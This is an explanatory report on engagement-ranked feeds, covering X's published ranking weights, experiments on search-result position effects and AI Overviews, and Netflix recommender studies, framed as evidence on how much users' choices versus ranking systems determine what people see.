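# User choice in engagement-ranked feeds as a test of oversight by selection

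## How a feed is built and where the user's choice enters

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts on X, videos on YouTube and TikTok, or films on Netflix. The candidate pool is all the items the system could show a given user. In the ranking step, the system scores the candidates and orders them, which determines what appears on the screen and where. On most large services, the score depends on predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. A feed ranked this way is an algorithmic feed, and it often includes accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

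Such a feed shows posts that software predicted the user would respond to. The user is free to read, like, skip or close any of them, but an optimizing system (one that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure) has already chosen the set.

Selection-based oversight means controlling an optimizing system by choosing among its proposals or rejecting them, without writing or changing them. A programmer who accepts or declines an AI model's proposed edits is overseeing the model this way. The approach is attractive because judging a proposal usually takes less time and skill than producing one. Its weakness is that whoever produces the shortlist may determine most of the outcome, especially when the shortlist is designed to win approval.

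Feeds are a good place to look for evidence because billions of people use them, the services record nearly every choice, and both companies and outside researchers have changed rankings and measured the results. They are an imperfect test, though, because people choose quickly, each choice has little consequence, and few users think of scrolling as supervision. Feeds also rank items by predicted approval, the system's estimate that a user will respond positively, but in practice the system nearly always predicts engagement, which includes furious replies.

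### X's For You feed, step by step

X is the only large social network whose ranking outsiders can read in some detail. It published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 but left out the most important numbers, the weights on each kind of engagement (PPC Land, 2026). The documentation described the code as representative of the internal model rather than identical to it. Researchers told Engadget that the code was of little use for understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X updated the code on 15 May and added the weights on 13 August. The account below follows the documentation that X (2026) published with the May version and adds the August weights.

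The first step is retrieval. When a user opens the feed, a component named Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts the user follows. A second component, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts using two neural networks. One turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals. The user's past behaviour therefore affects which strangers' posts reach the scoring stage.

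The system then filters out duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and subscriber-only posts the user cannot open. It also removes all posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and all posts containing a word the user has muted.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, then uses the user's engagement history to estimate how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions in response to each remaining post. Eleven show interest: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching the video, expanding the photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four are pressing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. Later versions of the code predict more than fifteen actions. The model scores each post separately, so a post's score does not depend on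 the others in the batch.

The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

Score = Σ (weight of action *i* × probability of action *i*)

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the August release, listed the weight given to each action. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply or a quote 5, and copying the link to share it 20. The negative weights were larger in magnitude: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

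The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, and the number of likes or reports a post has already collected does not enter the sum. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would never affect the order.

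X also keeps changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread on the code as of early December 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". An invented example with two posts and one user shows what a change of that size can do. The user's probabilities stay fixed, only three actions count, and the reply weight stays at 5.

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score, August weights | Score, December weights |
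|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.053 | 0.068 |
| Post B | 3% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.072 | 0.066 |

In August post B ranks first, and in December post A does. The user has not changed in any way.

The system makes a few adjustments before the last step, selection. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's close reading of the August code, describes them in order. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step separates similar posts. The system then takes the top 50 of a few thousand candidates, checks them against rules on such things as spam and violence, and shows 35. The extra 15 replace posts that fail the check. Placing the advertisements can change the order again.

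### Five points where a user can act

1. Picking an item. Likes, replies and the rest go into the engagement history, and the system uses that history both to retrieve posts and to predict responses to them. Slower signals count as well: in the August code each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score.

2. Following an account. This puts the account's recent posts into the pool, and its original posts escape the 25% discount. They also face fewer visibility rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted 26 checks that apply to strangers' posts and not to posts from followed accounts. Where two users follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20 instead of 5.

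3. Giving explicit feedback. Blocks, mutes and muted words work as rules, and the system removes the matching posts before it scores anything. "Not interested" is weaker. It is evidence for the model, which may then predict more rejections of similar posts. An analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the code that Twitter, as X then was, released in 2023, because users could spend a little time teaching the system what they did not want. It added that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. The effect also reaches other people: according to comments in the August code that Antipov described, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to users who behave similarly.

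4. Choosing the kind of feed. X has a separate "Following" tab that holds only posts from accounts the user follows. Moving to it takes the search for strangers' posts out of the process altogether.

5. Leaving. A user can close the app for an hour or delete the account. None of the fifteen predicted actions stands for closing the app, so leaving tells the system little about which post was to blame. It does matter to a company that lives on attention.

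Some of these powers go beyond selection in the strict sense, because a user who mutes a word or follows an account also affects which posts are in the pool. A user who only scrolls and taps has much less control than one who also maintains lists of followed accounts and muted words, and most findings about "users" average over both groups.

### Who does the narrowing

A rough way to compare the two contributions is to measure, in bits, how much each side narrows the options. Each bit halves the number of options, so going from eight to one takes three bits. In general, cutting *N* options to *n* takes log₂(*N*/*n*) bits.

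The size of X's pool is uncertain. The news aggregator Particle News, in *X Open-Sources Grok-Powered Recommendation Code for 'For You' Feed and Ads*, put it at over 100 million posts, which the system narrows to roughly 1,500 before assembling the feed. In an illustrative case, the pool holds 100 million posts, and the user sees 50 of them and opens one.

| Step | Options before | Options after | Bits |
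|---|---|---|---|
| The system picks what to show | 100,000,000 | 50 | 20.9 |
| The user picks what to open | 50 | 1 | 5.6 |

On this count the system does nearly four fifths of the narrowing, and that share changes little with different inputs. With 35 posts on the screen, as in the August code, the system accounts for 21.4 bits and the user for 5.1. A pool ten times larger would add only 3.3 bits to the system's part.

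The 20.9 bits do not measure how much the selection steers the user. A lottery that drew 50 posts at random from the same pool would also narrow it by 20.9 bits, without steering the user anywhere in particular. Much of the pool also consists of posts in languages the user cannot read or about things the user has never heard of. Discarding these posts takes work, but a user with unlimited time would have discarded them too.

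The count also depends on who is credited with each cut. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user follows 200 accounts with 1,000 recent posts between them, and reads a feed drawn only from those posts. The user's choice of accounts has cut 100 million posts to 1,000, which is 16.6 bits. If a ranking then cuts the 1,000 to 50, it contributes 4.3 bits, and the user's final pick contributes 5.6, as before. The user now contributes 22.2 of the 26.6 bits.

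Even in the For You feed, the system's share of the selection may reflect the user's own wishes. X trains the model on what people did, and the model takes in what this user did when it ranks posts. If someone has spent a year liking posts about chess and ignoring posts about football, a feed full of chess accurately reflects those decisions. The system narrows the options in a direction the user decided. We do not usually think that a good librarian who knows a regular reader's taste controls the reader, even though the librarian rules out far more books than the reader does.

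There are three reasons to doubt that the summary is always faithful. First, the user made those past choices from earlier rankings and could not click on anything the system never showed, which looks the same in the record as a lack of interest. This is the feedback loop, in which choices made from one ranking become the data that set the next. Second, X sets the weights, not the user. In the example of posts A and B, changing the weights reversed the order although every probability about the user stayed the same. Third, the model is trained on what people respond to, which can differ from what they want to see more of.

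### Two rival hypotheses

So the pipeline is compatible with two accounts of who is in charge. On one account, users' choices steer the ranking, and over time people get roughly what they would have picked anyway. On the other, the ranking steers users' choices. People mostly take what is near the top, so whoever sets the weights decides what they see, do and perhaps think. We cannot tell these accounts apart from a snapshot of a feed, because both lead us to expect a close match between what a user sees and what the user clicks on. We can distinguish them when either the ranking or users' preferences change and the other does not.

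| What changes | If choices steer | If the ranking steers |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking changes and users do not | Users scroll past, search or follow their way back to much the same things. Time spent, habits and opinions hold steady. | Users take up what the new ranking puts in front of them. Time spent, habits and possibly opinions shift with it. |
| Users change what they pick, reject or follow, and the ranking method does not change | Exposure, meaning what the system shows them, soon follows. | Exposure barely moves, or drifts back. |

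When a service changes its ranking, exposure changes almost by definition, so that result favours neither side. It is more informative to measure what people then choose, how long they stay, and what they believe some weeks later.

Each account may hold in some cases and not in others. The ranking might strongly affect which post a person reads next but barely affect how that person votes. It might also steer people who follow nobody but have little effect on people who curate their feeds. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the effect is for a particular outcome over a particular period.

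A randomized experiment can show whether a feed changes its users. Researchers let chance decide who gets the changed feed and who keeps the old one. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in every trait, including those nobody measured. If they differ afterwards by more than luck would explain, the change of feed is the cause. Comparing people who already use different feeds can't establish this. If users of a chronological feed are calmer about politics, the feed may have calmed them, or calm people may prefer that kind of feed.

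An experiment that changes the ranking for a few thousand users leaves the rest of the platform, including authors' incentives, unchanged. If a service changed the ranking for everybody, authors would adapt and the candidate pool would change. The experiment therefore shows how a ranking affects individual users on the existing platform, but not how it would affect the platform if everybody had it.

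Researchers measure the outcomes of experiments in different units, such as minutes, clicks, or points on a hostility scale. To compare effects, they often convert them into standard deviations (s.d.), where one s.d. is the usual spread of a measure across people. If people's daily time on an app typically differs from the average by about 20 minutes, a 2-minute cut is an effect of 0.1 s.d. For a measure that follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 s.d. would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, 0.5 s.d. to about the 69th, and 1 s.d. to about the 84th.

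## Search results: what the order does when the options stay the same

Search is the simplest place to change a ranking without changing the users. A person states their aim in a query, and the search engine returns about ten links. Researchers can swap two of the links without adding or removing any. If people chose purely on merit, each link would keep its clicks after the swap. Any clicks a link loses are due to the position effect, the part of an item's chance of being chosen that comes only from its place on the page.

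Neither ordinary click counts nor a snapshot of a feed can reveal the effect of order, because the ranking system already puts first what it predicts people will want.

### Swapping results in real searches

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension to separate the effect of a search result's position from its merit. The researchers personally recruited 85 people, who installed the extension and searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It stored that arrangement, so anyone who repeated a search saw the same order. In a trial round, users gave no sign of noticing the changes. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently at first because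 they knew they were in a study. This and other cleaning left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

Some searches showed the original page as a control, and the others showed one of six altered arrangements. Three of these swapped two ordinary results: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The fourth hid the shopping boxes, and the fifth hid both the shopping boxes and the advertisements at the top. The sixth hid the same items as the fifth and also swapped the first two results.

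When Google's top result moved down one place, its click rate fell from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%. When it moved down two places, the rate fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of well over half. Google's second result lost 39% of its clicks when it swapped places with the third.

In every arrangement, the link in first place got the most clicks on average. But the link Google had originally ranked first got more clicks in that position than its second- or third-ranked links did when placed there. People relied heavily on the order while still using some judgement.

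Other items on the page also took clicks from the ordinary results. Shopping boxes took 22.4% of clicks on the pages where they appeared, and advertisements took close to 30%. For searches that normally bring up a shopping box, the top result's click rate was 66% lower when it was moved to second place on a page with boxes and advertisements than when it was first on a page without them.

The volunteers were not a representative sample, but an earlier measurement gives a similar figure. The European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service, reported that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about 50%. The estimate for Bing was larger, but it is based on only about 600 searches.

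Neither measurement covers how much the searchers lost. If two pages answer a question equally well, a person who always opens the upper one saves effort and loses nothing. In the browser experiment, the position effect was larger for queries with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors suspect that the top results for such queries are more similar in relevance, though they did not test this.

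### Performative power

The experiment was a way of measuring performative power, which is how far a platform can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. The concept comes from *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner. To apply it, an investigator picks a population, an outcome and a set of changes the platform could make. For search, the definition is:

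Performative power = the largest value, over all arrangements *a* in the set, of the average over searches *q* of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here z₀(q) is the outcome of search *q* under the current arrangement, zₐ(q) is its outcome under arrangement *a*, and E is the expected value. If the outcome is 1 when the user clicks on Google's top result and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of searches in which arrangement *a* changes whether the user clicks on that result.

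Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, so the experiment cannot measure that share directly. It can compare click rates between randomly chosen groups of searches, and the difference gives a minimum for the share. If an arrangement lowers the click rate by 27 percentage points, it must have changed the outcome of at least 27% of searches. The true share could be higher, because some users may have switched towards the result while others switched away. Google's performative power, measured on this outcome, is therefore at least 0.27. More drastic changes would probably raise the figure, because according to the Commission, the first result on Google's second page gets only about 1% of clicks.

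Performative power is an ability, so a company can have it without using it. Its size also depends on which outcome is measured. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors give the example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. They assume that a rearrangement can remove 53% of those clicks, which is four fifths of the 66% loss they measured. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). In this calculation it could not redirect the rest, largely because visitors arrive by other routes or find the site lower down the page.

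### What Google showed and what people chose

A second line of research attributes much more to users' choices. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) compared the news that Google showed people with the news they went on to read. The researchers surveyed Americans about their party identification around the 2018 and 2020 elections and asked them to install a browser extension that saved copies of the Google results on their screens. From these copies and browsing records, the researchers built three measures: exposure (the links Google showed), follows (the results people opened) and overall engagement (all the pages they visited, whether or not through Google).

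The preprint's exposure data cover 105,327 result pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The published analysis used 275 participants from 2018 and 418 from 2020, according to Northeastern University. Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the preprint's figures for the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

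| | Exposure on Google | Follows from Google | Overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |

In both years Google showed the two groups similar news, but their choices differed more. On this scale, the 2020 gap in exposure was about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in overall engagement was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. There was little sign of a filter bubble, in which an algorithm shows people more and more of what they already agree with. The small differences in exposure largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms.

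After the same adjustments, strong Republicans still opened more right-leaning results than independents did, but strong Democrats did not differ consistently from independents. Overall engagement is also an imperfect measure of free choice, since some of the visits it counts may have started from a link in a social media feed.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, reached a similar conclusion from about 14 billion result pages on Bing. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing. Searches for the name of a site that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable, such as "breitbart", made up less than 2% of the searches in their samples but led to 82% of all visits from search to unreliable sites. In other searches, the chance of ending up on such a site was 0.3% to 0.4%.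 The researchers could not tell how people had come to want those sites, and they called the role of algorithms in forming such preferences an open question.

### Why both findings can hold

Robertson and colleagues measured differences between groups of people, whereas Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured a shift in the average across all users. A ranking can move all users in the same direction without changing the differences between them. Suppose a search returns two similar election reports, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

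| | Democrats who open the left-leaning report | Republicans who open it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning report first | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Right-leaning report first | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Changing the order moves both parties by 20 points but leaves the gap between them the same. A researcher who saw only one of the orders would correctly find that partisans choose differently from the same page, but could not tell how much the order mattered. The finding that users' choices were more partisan than their results is therefore good evidence against a filter bubble in Google Search, but it does not rule out a large influence by Google on what people read.

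Interests and habits affect whether people search at all, what they type and which outlets they visit directly. Once people face a page of roughly similar links, position has a large effect on which one they open. Ulloa and Kacperski (2022), in *Search engine effects on news consumption*, found both patterns in the browsing of 280 people. Away from Google, participants made an average of 88% of their news visits to their three favourite outlets. On a page of Google results, rank strongly predicted whether someone would open an outlet's article, but how often they had visited that outlet before did not. The study did not randomize the order, so relevance may explain part of the rank effect. People chose the top link 32% of the time when it was news and 47% of the time when it was not.

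Typing a query gives searchers more control than they would have if they only chose among links, because the query largely determines which links can appear. It can also carry their assumptions into the results. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's prior beliefs correlated weakly but consistently with the slant of their search terms (0.13 to 0.24 across six topics). They then randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic.

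In another of their experiments, participants wrote their own query about the health effects of a food or drink. The search engine secretly ignored the query and returned Google results for either the item's "health benefits" or its "health risks". People who got the benefits results came away with a more favourable view of the item, yet both groups rated their results about equally useful and relevant. People can easily judge whether results are on topic, but it is much harder for them to notice what is missing.

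### When an AI answer comes first

The browser experiment and the comparisons of exposure with choice all used data from before May 2024, when Google began a broad rollout of AI Overviews in the United States. These AI-written summaries, which usually appear above the links, change the options as well as the order, because many people can now get an answer without opening a link.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query, but questions that trigger an overview may still need fewer clicks.

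*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) removed that doubt with an experiment in January and February 2026. A browser extension hid the overviews from 374 randomly chosen people and moved the links up to fill the space, while 396 others kept the normal page. In searches that would trigger an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for those who did not. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. In searches with no overview to hide, the groups did not differ detectably.

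Position seems to matter here too. Hiding the overview made a difference only in searches where it would have appeared at the top of the page. When it was shown there, the highest-ranked links lost the most clicks. But Google chose where to place the overview, so these searches may have differed from the others in other ways.

More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to their results or were unsure. Hiding the overviews also did not measurably change how easy people found it to get information or how good they thought the results were. So a large change in what people opened gave Google almost no complaints to learn from.

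Chat assistants give users even less to select from. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on American desktop computers led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the difference per question is probably wider.

The order of search results can also affect an AI assistant that searches the web. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which ten AI models searched pages containing the same documents, some supporting a right answer and some a wrong one. Changing which kind came first shifted the answers of nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one model.

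Other tests found weaker effects. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an exploratory analysis suggested that ranking a page first rather than lower made an AI search agent 16 points more likely to cite it, but a follow-up on new pairs of pages found almost no effect of rank. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and AI agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and people favoured early positions more than most of the AI models did.

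## Netflix: separating taste, targeting and exposure

Unlike someone typing a search query, a person who opens Netflix often has no title in mind and starts from a homepage filled by a recommender system. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who worked at Netflix, reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* that this page typically had about 40 rows of up to 75 titles each, but that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at only 10 to 20 titles. They estimated that the recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed, and that the other 20% came from search.

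The 80% figure measures how people reached what they watched, not what they would have watched if Netflix had recommended something else. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, illustrated the problem with a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. The click is attributed to the recommender, but someone shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway.

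To separate the two, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Because demand for the second product had not risen, they could attribute the extra clicks on it to the recommendation. They found more than 4,000 products with such jumps in the browsing records of 2.1 million people, and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. But Amazon's customers often know what they need, so the share could be lower for people looking for something to watch.

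### A model of what people watch

Kevin Zielnicki, Guy Aridor and four co-authors addressed the question for Netflix in 2025 and revised their study in June 2026. Aridor teaches marketing at Northwestern University, whose business school magazine, Kellogg Insight, described the work in *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026). The co-authors work at Netflix, which has a commercial interest in the value of its recommender. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's records.

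The researchers used 35 days of viewing in February and March 2025 by about two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. In their model, each user either watches one title on a given day or watches nothing. The user picks whichever option has the highest utility, a score for how attractive it is at that moment. Simplified, the score for a title is:

Utility = taste + bonus (only if Netflix recommends the title) + chance

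The model calculates the taste term much as X's retrieval step does, from one list of numbers for each title and another for each user. It learns the titles' lists from viewing data alone and calculates each user's list from what that user has watched so far, so the estimate of taste changes over time. The titles' lists look sensible, with *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from action films.

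A recommendation can make the user aware of a title and suggest that it would suit them, and the bonus represents both effects. The size of the bonus depends on the title and on whether Netflix puts the title on the large billboard, in the top 25 recommendations or in the top 100, so the bonus includes position effects like those in search.

Taste and bonus are hard to tell apart because Netflix recommends titles to the people it expects to like them. If fans of dating shows watch a dating show that Netflix recommended, either term could explain it. The researchers used the fact that Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn from the results. Two users with the same history therefore sometimes see different titles, and the difference in what they then watch gives an estimate of the bonus.

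The researchers checked the model with a randomized experiment that ran for five weeks in eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of titles more often, such as films or series, and showed a random selection of other titles less often. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. For example, if the demoted titles lost 100 plays and one series gained 12, then 12% of the lost viewing went to that series. They fitted the model to users outside the eight groups and used it to predict these percentages. The correlation between the predicted and measured percentages was 0.86.

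This is good evidence that the model captures how people substitute one title for another when the recommendations change a little. The experiment altered the homepage about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing the whole recommender would be a far larger change, which nobody tested on real users.

### Replacing the recommender

The researchers simulated that larger change with three substitutes. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day.

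| Replacement for the 2025 recommender | How it picks titles | Simulated change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | An older personalized method that infers tastes from who watched what | −4% |
| Popularity | The most-watched titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random | Titles drawn by chance | −16% |

Matrix factorization won a $1 million prize from Netflix in 2009, according to Kellogg Insight. Fifteen years of further work on the recommender thus accounted for about 4% of viewing days in the simulation. With random recommendations, 84% of the viewing remained. The simulation still let people search for titles and held their tastes fixed.

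The 16% loss is much smaller than the 80% of hours that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credited to the recommender's influence. The comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things ten years apart, and a page of random titles is still a page of recommendations. But we would expect such a gap if many people who follow a recommendation would otherwise have found something else. A 2012 experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite is also consistent with this explanation. A Latin American shopping site turned recommendations on or off at random for 600,000 users, and those who had them viewed only 5–9% more pages.

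A simulation that counts viewing days shows little about which titles people watch. Without Netflix's recommendation, a user might watch a famous sitcom instead of a Danish thriller, and the count would be the same. However, the researchers found that viewing became less diverse under both matrix factorization and popularity ranking, so the recommender affects what people watch as well as how much.

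More viewing may not leave people better off, either. A person who watches an episode and later wishes they had gone to bed still adds to engagement. The researchers declined to draw precise conclusions about users' welfare from the model because a recommendation can raise viewing for reasons that may or may not be good for the user.

### Splitting the gap in viewing

The researchers used the same model to explain why people watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. A user who gets a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't, and the researchers divided that gap into three parts.

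The table shows how the division works for an invented drama, *The Lighthouse Keepers*. For each situation, it gives the number of people out of every 100,000 who watch the drama on one day. The counts are also invented, but they give the same percentages as the study.

| | Netflix does not show it | Netflix shows it | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 25 | 93 | +68 |
| Users Netflix targets | 538 | 1,025 | +487 |

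The gap to explain is the difference between 1,025 and 25, which is 1,000 viewers.

1. Prior taste. Even when Netflix does not show them the drama, 538 of the targeted users watch it, compared with 25 average users. That difference of 513 is 51.3% of the gap. The recommender found these people but did not cause them to watch.

2. Mere exposure. Showing the drama to average users adds 68 viewers, or 6.8% of the gap. This is what a recommendation would achieve if Netflix knew nothing about the person.

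3. Targeting. Showing it to targeted users adds 487 viewers, which is 419 more than the same recommendation adds among average users. These 419 viewers are the remaining 41.9%.

Exposure accounts for a small share of the gap, but its proportional effect on an average user is large. In the study, recommending a title to a random user added nearly three times the viewing it would otherwise have had. The absolute increase is small because few random users would watch a given title without a recommendation.

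The model gives every user the same bonus for the same title in the same kind of slot. Targeted users respond more because they are already closer to watching, so the same bonus leads more of them to watch. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. The model cannot represent the possibility that some people are more easily swayed than others with the same tastes, and that Netflix has learned to find them.

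The split between taste, targeting and exposure also depends on the recommender. With random recommendations, exposure accounts for nearly everything, because there is no targeting. With matrix factorization, the three parts are roughly equal. Targeting's large share therefore reflects the system Netflix ran in 2025, and would have been smaller under an earlier recommender with the same users and catalogue.

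Moderately popular titles gain most from targeting. Almost everyone already knows the biggest hits, and the most obscure titles appeal to so few people that Netflix struggles to find those viewers. A title in between could appeal to many people who may never come across it. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that many titles would probably get little viewing if Netflix did not recommend them to the right people.

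### Whose choice was it?

These figures can support both hypotheses about who steers. The largest part of the gap is prior taste, as we would expect if users' choices steer the system. Of the 1,025 targeted users who watch *The Lighthouse Keepers* when Netflix shows it, 538 would have watched it anyway. The other 487 might well have watched something else, which would explain why total viewing falls so little in the simulations.

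But the recommendation nearly doubles the drama's audience among those users, and 86% of that increase (419 of 487) comes from targeting. Targeting is done by the ranking, which depends on knowledge of the user. Users supply most of that knowledge by watching things, but Netflix decides how to use it. Suppose a viewer would be equally happy with either of two dramas and Netflix shows only one. The viewer will probably watch that one and have no complaint, and engagement will be the same whichever drama Netflix chose. Users therefore seem to mostly control whether they watch anything, while Netflix has a large influence on which of several suitable titles they watch.

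The 51.3% attributed to users probably includes some influence from earlier recommendations, because the model estimates taste from viewing histories that those recommendations shaped. If someone first tried Danish thrillers last year because Netflix recommended one, the model would count their liking for the genre as prior taste. The researchers had only 35 days of viewing data, too short a period to trace where such tastes came from. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) used simulated users to examine recommenders trained on this kind of data. The users' behaviour became more alike, with no corresponding gain in utility.

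### A randomized test of better recommendations

A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), relies much less on a model than the first. It analyses a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran from February to April 2025. Five of its six authors also worked on the first study, and Netflix employed all six during the project.

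Netflix froze the recommender for one randomly chosen group and kept updating it for the other. The updates included twelve major changes, such as new ways of ranking particular rows and different weights on the outcomes the system predicts. None of them changed the page design, so only the ranking differed between the groups. That makes the experiment close to ideal for telling the two hypotheses apart.

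The updated recommender showed fewer of the most popular titles (the top 5% by number of plays). It mostly replaced them with titles from the next 45%. The least-watched half of the catalogue hardly gained. Viewing shifted in the same direction.

To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share of the total and added up the squares. Ten titles with equal shares would score 0.1, and two would score 0.5. The score fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, so users' viewing partly followed the change in what Netflix showed them. The ratio of the two figures is only a rough measure of how much it followed, because plays also include titles that people searched for or had already started, and squaring gives extra weight to the most popular titles.

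| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

These effects are small, but the experiment measured only about two months of improvements to a system that was already good. The rise in viewing days is about 5% of the loss that the first study simulated for a return to matrix factorization. Netflix had also tested each update separately and kept those that seemed to improve members' experience, so some increase in viewing was predictable. The experiment can't show how users would react to a ranking that served them worse.

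Aridor and colleagues explain the move away from hits with a simple theory of how a recommender handles weak evidence. It scores a title roughly like this:

Score = general popularity + *w* × evidence of this user's particular taste

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when the algorithm makes better use of data and when many people have watched the title, which gives the system more data about who likes it. Suppose a hit has a popularity of 5 and the system has no particular evidence about whether the user would like it. A lesser-known drama has a popularity of 3 and evidence of 4 in its favour. If *w* is 0.4, the drama scores 4.6 and the user gets the hit. If a better algorithm raises *w* to 0.6, the drama scores 5.4 and replaces the hit. On this account, a weak recommender relies more on what other people chose, and improving it gives more influence to the user's own record.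 Improvements also lead users to rely on recommendations a little more, as the last row of the table shows.

It is less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. Users with the updated recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But they also started more titles, and the proportions they watched for that long and rated positively both fell slightly. The researchers suggest the extra titles were marginal ones people would otherwise have skipped. When they tried to allow for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited users better or worse than the old ones.

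Netflix has since tested a more radical redesign, *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the usual series of separate ranking steps with one transformer that takes the user's history as a prompt and generates the whole homepage. In live tests, it substantially raised the company's main measure of engagement. In offline tests, further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful pages, also made the homepages more diverse, although the objective did not include diversity.

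## YouTube: comparing real users with bots that only follow recommendations

Netflix can test its recommender by changing it for millions of subscribers. Outside researchers have no such access to YouTube, although the argument over whether recommendations steer people has been fiercest there. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who warned that YouTube's recommender might be one of the century's most powerful tools for radicalizing people. It also gives YouTube's own figure that recommendations account for 70% of watch time. That figure does not measure what people would have watched otherwise, and neither does Netflix's 80%. In 2019 YouTube changed the system to recommend less of what it calls borderline content. Most of the good evidence dates from after that change, and outsiders cannot rerun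 the older version.

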